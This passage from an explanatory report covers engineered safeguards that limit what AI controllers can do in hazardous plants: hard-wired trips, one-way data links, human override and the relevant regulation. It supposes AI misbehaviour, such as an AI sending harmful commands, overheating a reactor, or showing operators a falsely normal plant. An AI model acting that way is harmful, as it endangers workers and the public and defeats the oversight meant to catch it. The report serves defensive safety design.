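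A hard-wired trip acts if the vessel overheats anyway. In a simple version, a sealed bulb of liquid expands as it warms and pushes a switch open at 100°C, a setting that a person must change with a screwdriver. Opening the switch cuts the current that holds the feed valve open, and a spring then shuts the valve.

A relief valve protects the vessel, but the gas it releases can still harm people nearby. At Bhopal the relief valve opened and the tank survived, but the gas escaped through a vent because the equipment that should have destroyed it was out of service or overwhelmed. A relief valve can also be too small, because engineers size it for the fastest reaction they expect. If reaction rates double with every 10°C, a valve sized for a reaction at 120°C might have to release gas about four times as fast at 140°C.

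A gap in a pipe is the simplest mechanical limit. A technician can leave out a section of the pipe between the acid tank and the vessel, and bolt it in only when a recipe needs acid. While the section is out, no command can send acid to the vessel.

The table compares how these safeguards would work against three accidents that an AI might cause.

| Safeguard | Too much feed and no cooling | Vessel drained onto the ground | Wrong chemical sent to the vessel |
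|---|---|---|---|
| Small feed tank | Prevents a burst if nobody refills it too soon | No effect | No effect if the chemical arrives by another pipe |
| Plate in the pipe | Slows the heating so that the trip has time | Slows the spill if the drain has a plate too | Slows the flow |
| Hard-wired trip | Closes the feed at the limit | No effect | May act too late |
| Relief valve | Saves the vessel but may release its contents | No effect | Saves the vessel if the valve is big enough |
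| Missing pipe section | No effect | Prevents it if the gap is in the drain | Prevents it |

A one-way data link would prevent an AI from triggering any of these accidents with commands sent over the network. The link has a light transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so readings can leave the plant's network but no commands can enter. In December 2025, security agencies from the US, Australia and five other countries recommended a similar arrangement in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Plants would push data out to AI systems instead of giving those systems a lasting connection inwards. An AI that receives data through a one-way link can only advise, so the link won't work for an AI that has to control the plant. The link can still protect the safety instrumented system, which would send out its readings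 and accept no commands from the network.

### Designing for a hostile controller

Idaho National Laboratory, which ran the reactor experiment at Purdue, has turned this approach into a method called cyber-informed engineering. Engineers start with the worst physical outcomes and work out which digital commands could cause them. They then change the equipment so that those commands cannot cause those outcomes, because they assume an attacker will eventually get past the digital defences.

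In a 2007 test at the laboratory, engineers wrecked a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator by repeatedly opening and closing its circuit breakers when it was out of step with the grid. Each reconnection wrenched the machine. The commands were ordinary, but their timing made them harmful. A separate relay that stops the breaker from closing unless the generator and the grid are in step would prevent this, whether the command came from a hacker, a faulty program or a rogue AI.

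The method also suits a company that buys its AI from a supplier, because a plant that cannot inspect the AI's code can still install a smaller tank. CDC distinguishes between precautions an organisation can take by redesigning its own work and those only the software's developers can take.

Physical safeguards have drawbacks. A plant that halves its stock of a toxic chemical may need twice as many deliveries, which moves part of the risk onto the roads. Replacing a large vessel in an existing plant can be very expensive, so designers have far more freedom before construction than afterwards.

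The settings are also coarse. A trip set at 100°C suits a recipe that runs at 80°C, but it will often fire needlessly if the same vessel makes a product at 95°C, and it will act too late for a product that starts to run away at 70°C. A kernel could apply a different limit to each recipe. The parts also deteriorate. Springs corrode, hardened product can glue a relief valve shut, and the hole in a plate slowly widens. Plants have to test these parts, and the safeguard may be out of action during the test.

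Pathogens are the hardest case, because a laboratory has no pressure to relieve and keeping a smaller stock gains little time. The nearest equivalent to inherently safer design is to work with a harmless substitute, such as a bacterium that needs a nutrient found only in the laboratory. If the research requires the dangerous organism, the laboratory can keep it in a locked store that no robot can reach.

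### The optimiser and the protector

Koelemij writes that AI safety research has produced many layers of protection but very little that resembles inherently safer design. For example, training a model to refuse a dangerous request leaves its ability to carry out the request intact. In a plant, the closest equivalent to inherently safer design is to withhold authority from the AI. If the AI has no connection to the drain valve, it cannot open the valve, regardless of the goals it learned in training.

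Under Koelemij's rule, an AI may optimise a plant only if people limit its authority, monitor it and can overrule it, and it may never protect the plant or change its trip settings. He also wants protection layers to be independently validated and deterministic, so that the same readings always produce the same response. A learned system that keeps changing is hard to validate even once. The rule also prevents a conflict of interest, since a controller rewarded for output should not decide when output has to stop.

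There are good reasons to give learned controllers a role in emergencies. A trip has one response, chosen in advance by its designers, while a real emergency may combine faults that nobody considered together. People also struggle with the volume of information. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms, about one every two and a half seconds. An AI could read them all, work out that one blocked outlet explained most of them and respond within a second.

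Emergencies are so rare that an AI has little real data to learn from. A simulator can supply more, but it is least reliable in the extreme conditions that matter most. Instruments also fail in fires and explosions, so the AI would have to make its most important decisions with poor information.

A plant can get part of the benefit by letting the AI add protection but never remove it. For example, the reactor's feed valve might stay open only while both the hard-wired trip and the AI allow it. The AI could then close the feed at 85°C if it detected early signs of trouble, and the trip would still work as before if the AI missed them. This arrangement suits only plants where a needless shutdown is harmless.

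The case for a learned controller is strongest once an accident has exhausted the planned safeguards, when its suggestions might be better than anything else available. But the connections it would need to control the plant are a danger during normal operation. Staff could keep them physically disconnected until they turn a key, and could still ask the AI for advice in the meantime. This is consistent with Koelemij's rule as long as the fixed safeguards come first and the AI cannot weaken them.

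### Whether a person can step in

Most plans for using AI in hazardous facilities include a human who can overrule it. How much protection that person adds depends on how quickly things go wrong and where the person gets information.

Suppose the hotter reactor has an alarm at 170°C, 12 degrees below its trip. If the temperature rises at 0.5°C per second, the fastest normal rate, an operator has 24 seconds to notice the alarm, understand it and act. At the 1.5°C per second that an AI could cause, the operator has eight seconds. Process safety engineers commonly count an operator's response as a protection layer only if the operator has at least ten minutes to respond, and even then they assume the response fails about one time in ten. By that standard, the alarm counts only if the temperature rises no faster than 1.2°C per minute. CISA's guidance urges caution with AI that directly influences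 control, because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

People have much more to offer against slow changes, such as a setpoint that creeps up by half a degree a week. Here time is plentiful, but nothing prompts anyone to look, and the operator may be looking at a screen that the AI prepared. Suppose an operator with honest readings would miss one problem in ten, and there is a 50% chance that the AI is showing a normal plant when the real one is in trouble. The chance that the operator fails is

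0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

so a safeguard that should have stopped nine problems out of ten stops fewer than half. The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, including separate temperature and vibration sensors and their own senses. A gauge on the vessel that shares no wiring with the AI is cheap and would restore much of the lost protection.

False alarms cause a similar loss. If an AI that watches for emergencies raises one false alarm a week, and a real emergency occurs once in ten years, operators will see about 520 false alarms for each real one, so they would have good reason to expect the next alarm to be false.

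Manual skill is harder to preserve. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. If an AI runs a unit 99% of the time, an operator who works 1,600 hours a year controls it by hand for only about 16 hours, and perhaps never in difficult conditions. Simulators and scheduled manual operation can help, but managers have to accept that manual operation may lower output.

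A company can also require a person to approve each action in advance. Operators at Yokkaichi had adjusted the valves about every 15 minutes. At that rate, a person would have about 32 actions to approve in an eight-hour shift and could consider each one properly. An AI that changed something every ten seconds would need 2,880 approvals in the same shift, and the operator would soon be approving them without thinking.

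Human override is most useful for decisions that are slow, rare or hard to reverse, such as extending the AI's authority or accepting an unusual delivery of chemicals. For fast events, a hard-wired stop button is better than manual control. It cuts the current to the feed valve, needs almost no skill and works whatever the AI does. In most fast runaways, though, the automatic trip will act before anyone presses the button.

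### Whether safeguards can raise the total risk

Everything so far assumes that adding a safeguard makes a plant safer. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that for AI the opposite may be true. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, only postpone it until she is higher, so a friend who wants to protect her should refuse. The version for AI has four premises:

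1. AI will eventually have a safety failure, which they define as an event that directly kills 10,000 people or more.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that AI can be expected to have reached when it first fails.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle. Anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to say which premise is false.

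The argument fits a safety kernel uncomfortably well. Suppose an AI that adjusts two valves has a 1% chance per year of causing an accident, which would kill one person. The expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year. The company then installs a kernel that fails one time in 1,000. Reassured, it lets the AI run the whole site, where an accident would kill 2,000 people. The expected toll is now

0.01 × 0.001 × 2,000 = 0.02

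deaths a year. The kernel works exactly as well as its makers promised, and the danger has doubled. This happens whenever the harm of an accident grows by a larger factor than its probability falls.

The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the second premise. If the whole-site accident would kill 500 people instead of 2,000, the expected toll falls to 0.005 deaths a year, half the original figure. The first accident would be 500 times worse, but it would happen about once in 100,000 years instead of once in 100. The argument is based only on how bad the first failure is and leaves out how long people live safely before it. That omission matters less when the failure would end humanity, since nobody would be left to benefit from a better safety record afterwards, but a long delay would still be valuable.

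Cappelen and colleagues anticipate the optimistic reply that safety might improve faster than AI becomes dangerous. They answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires precision that causing damage does not. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, it would sometimes fall behind, and one lapse might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

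This answer is weaker for a chemical plant than for AI in general. According to a footnote, if there is a maximum level of damage, the argument applies only until that level is reached. A single chemical site has such a maximum, so its kernel does not have to keep improving forever. A laboratory with dangerous pathogens has no firm maximum, and if thousands of companies installed the same AI because of the kernel, the maximum would be much higher.

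Another reply is that people learn from failures. The objection is that if safety measures make each failure worse, they make a series of failures worse too. But this assumes that people learn only from failures that cause harm. A kernel records every command it refuses, so a company could discover that its AI had tried to overheat the reactor and withdraw the AI's authority before anyone was hurt.

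A third reply is to reduce the harm of a failure instead of its probability. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with very powerful AI, and warn that it may also delay failures until they are worse. But they accept that it could be a great idea to provide safeguards that work like handles fixed to a cliff, which make a fall less likely and let a climber slow herself if she falls. Keeping smaller stocks of chemicals is better still, because it reduces the most harm a release could do. A company could use the smaller stocks to justify giving the AI more authority, but the AI would then have less to release.

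For plants, the third premise is the most open to doubt. Managers decide which valves the AI controls, and they could install a kernel without extending the AI's authority. If they would have extended that authority anyway, the kernel can only help. The premise holds if they extend the AI's authority because of the kernel. That is plausible, since a kernel's main commercial attraction is that it lets an untrusted AI do more. At Yokkaichi, the existing alarms and interlocks were part of the case for letting an AI move the valves.

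A company can guard against this by deciding separately whether to install the kernel and whether to give the AI more authority. Before giving the AI more authority, it would compare the expected harm of the plant with both the kernel and the extra authority to that of the plant as it stands, not to that of an imaginary plant where the AI has full authority and no kernel.

### What law and guidance require

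No major text on AI in hazardous plants adopts Koelemij's rule in full. The joint guidance from December 2025 comes closest. The agencies state that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial control systems. They also advise plants to limit AI control without a human in the loop and to set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control. The guidance is voluntary, and CISA notes that it does not override existing legal duties.

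The nuclear regulators of Britain, Canada and the United States published joint principles on AI in September 2024. The regulators start from existing nuclear safety engineering and ask operators to match their precautions to the AI's autonomy and the consequences if it fails. The principles create no new legal duties, but each regulator can already refuse a safety case it finds unconvincing.

In Great Britain, workplace safety law sets goals and leaves the method to the company, so it covers AI without naming it. HSE expects a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects health and safety, and measures that reduce the risk, including from cyber attacks, "so far as is reasonably practicable." British courts have long read this phrase as requiring a company to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A company would find it hard to justify leaving out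 a cheap steel plate. The approach adapts easily to new technology, but benchmarks for AI are still developing, so a company has little guidance in advance on how much separation between AI and protection is enough.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more specific and imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. The act allows an AI to serve as a safety component if it meets the requirements for high-risk systems.

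The treatment of an AI that only optimises is less clear. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, exclude systems that improve efficiency or reduce costs without directly protecting anything. Two months later, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act so that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation is not a safety component, but any AI whose failure "would endanger health and safety" is. An AI that sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks to save money might therefore count as a safety component if a bad dose could poison people.

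Under the draft guidelines, companies deciding whether an AI is a safety component should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A company with a good safety kernel might argue that its AI cannot endanger anyone and so is not subject to the high-risk duties. The safeguard would then reduce legal scrutiny of the AI as well as the danger from it, which is the pattern that worries Cappelen and colleagues.

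Many hazardous sites fall outside these categories. Chemical plants are not on the list, and according to the European Commission's draft, neither are oil refineries or the nuclear parts of power stations. Under the draft, a waterworks counts only if its government has formally identified the operator as critical. Some AI at these sites may still count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates. Chemical sites must also follow the EU's separate law on major accidents, which applies regardless of who or what runs the plant.

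#### Montana

Montana passed one of the few laws written for infrastructure under AI control. The bill's first version, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), would have required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. It would also have required yearly tests of a fallback plan for running the facility without the AI.

Legislators removed both requirements. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which the governor signed in April, requires an operator to develop a "reasonable" risk management policy that takes account of a recognised AI standard, but only after deploying the AI. The duty applies to AI that makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision". The act does not define that term, so it is uncertain whether moving a valve would qualify. Most of the act limits the government's power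 to restrict computing. The Montana Free Press' *Senate Bill 212* (2025) page still describes the measure as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".
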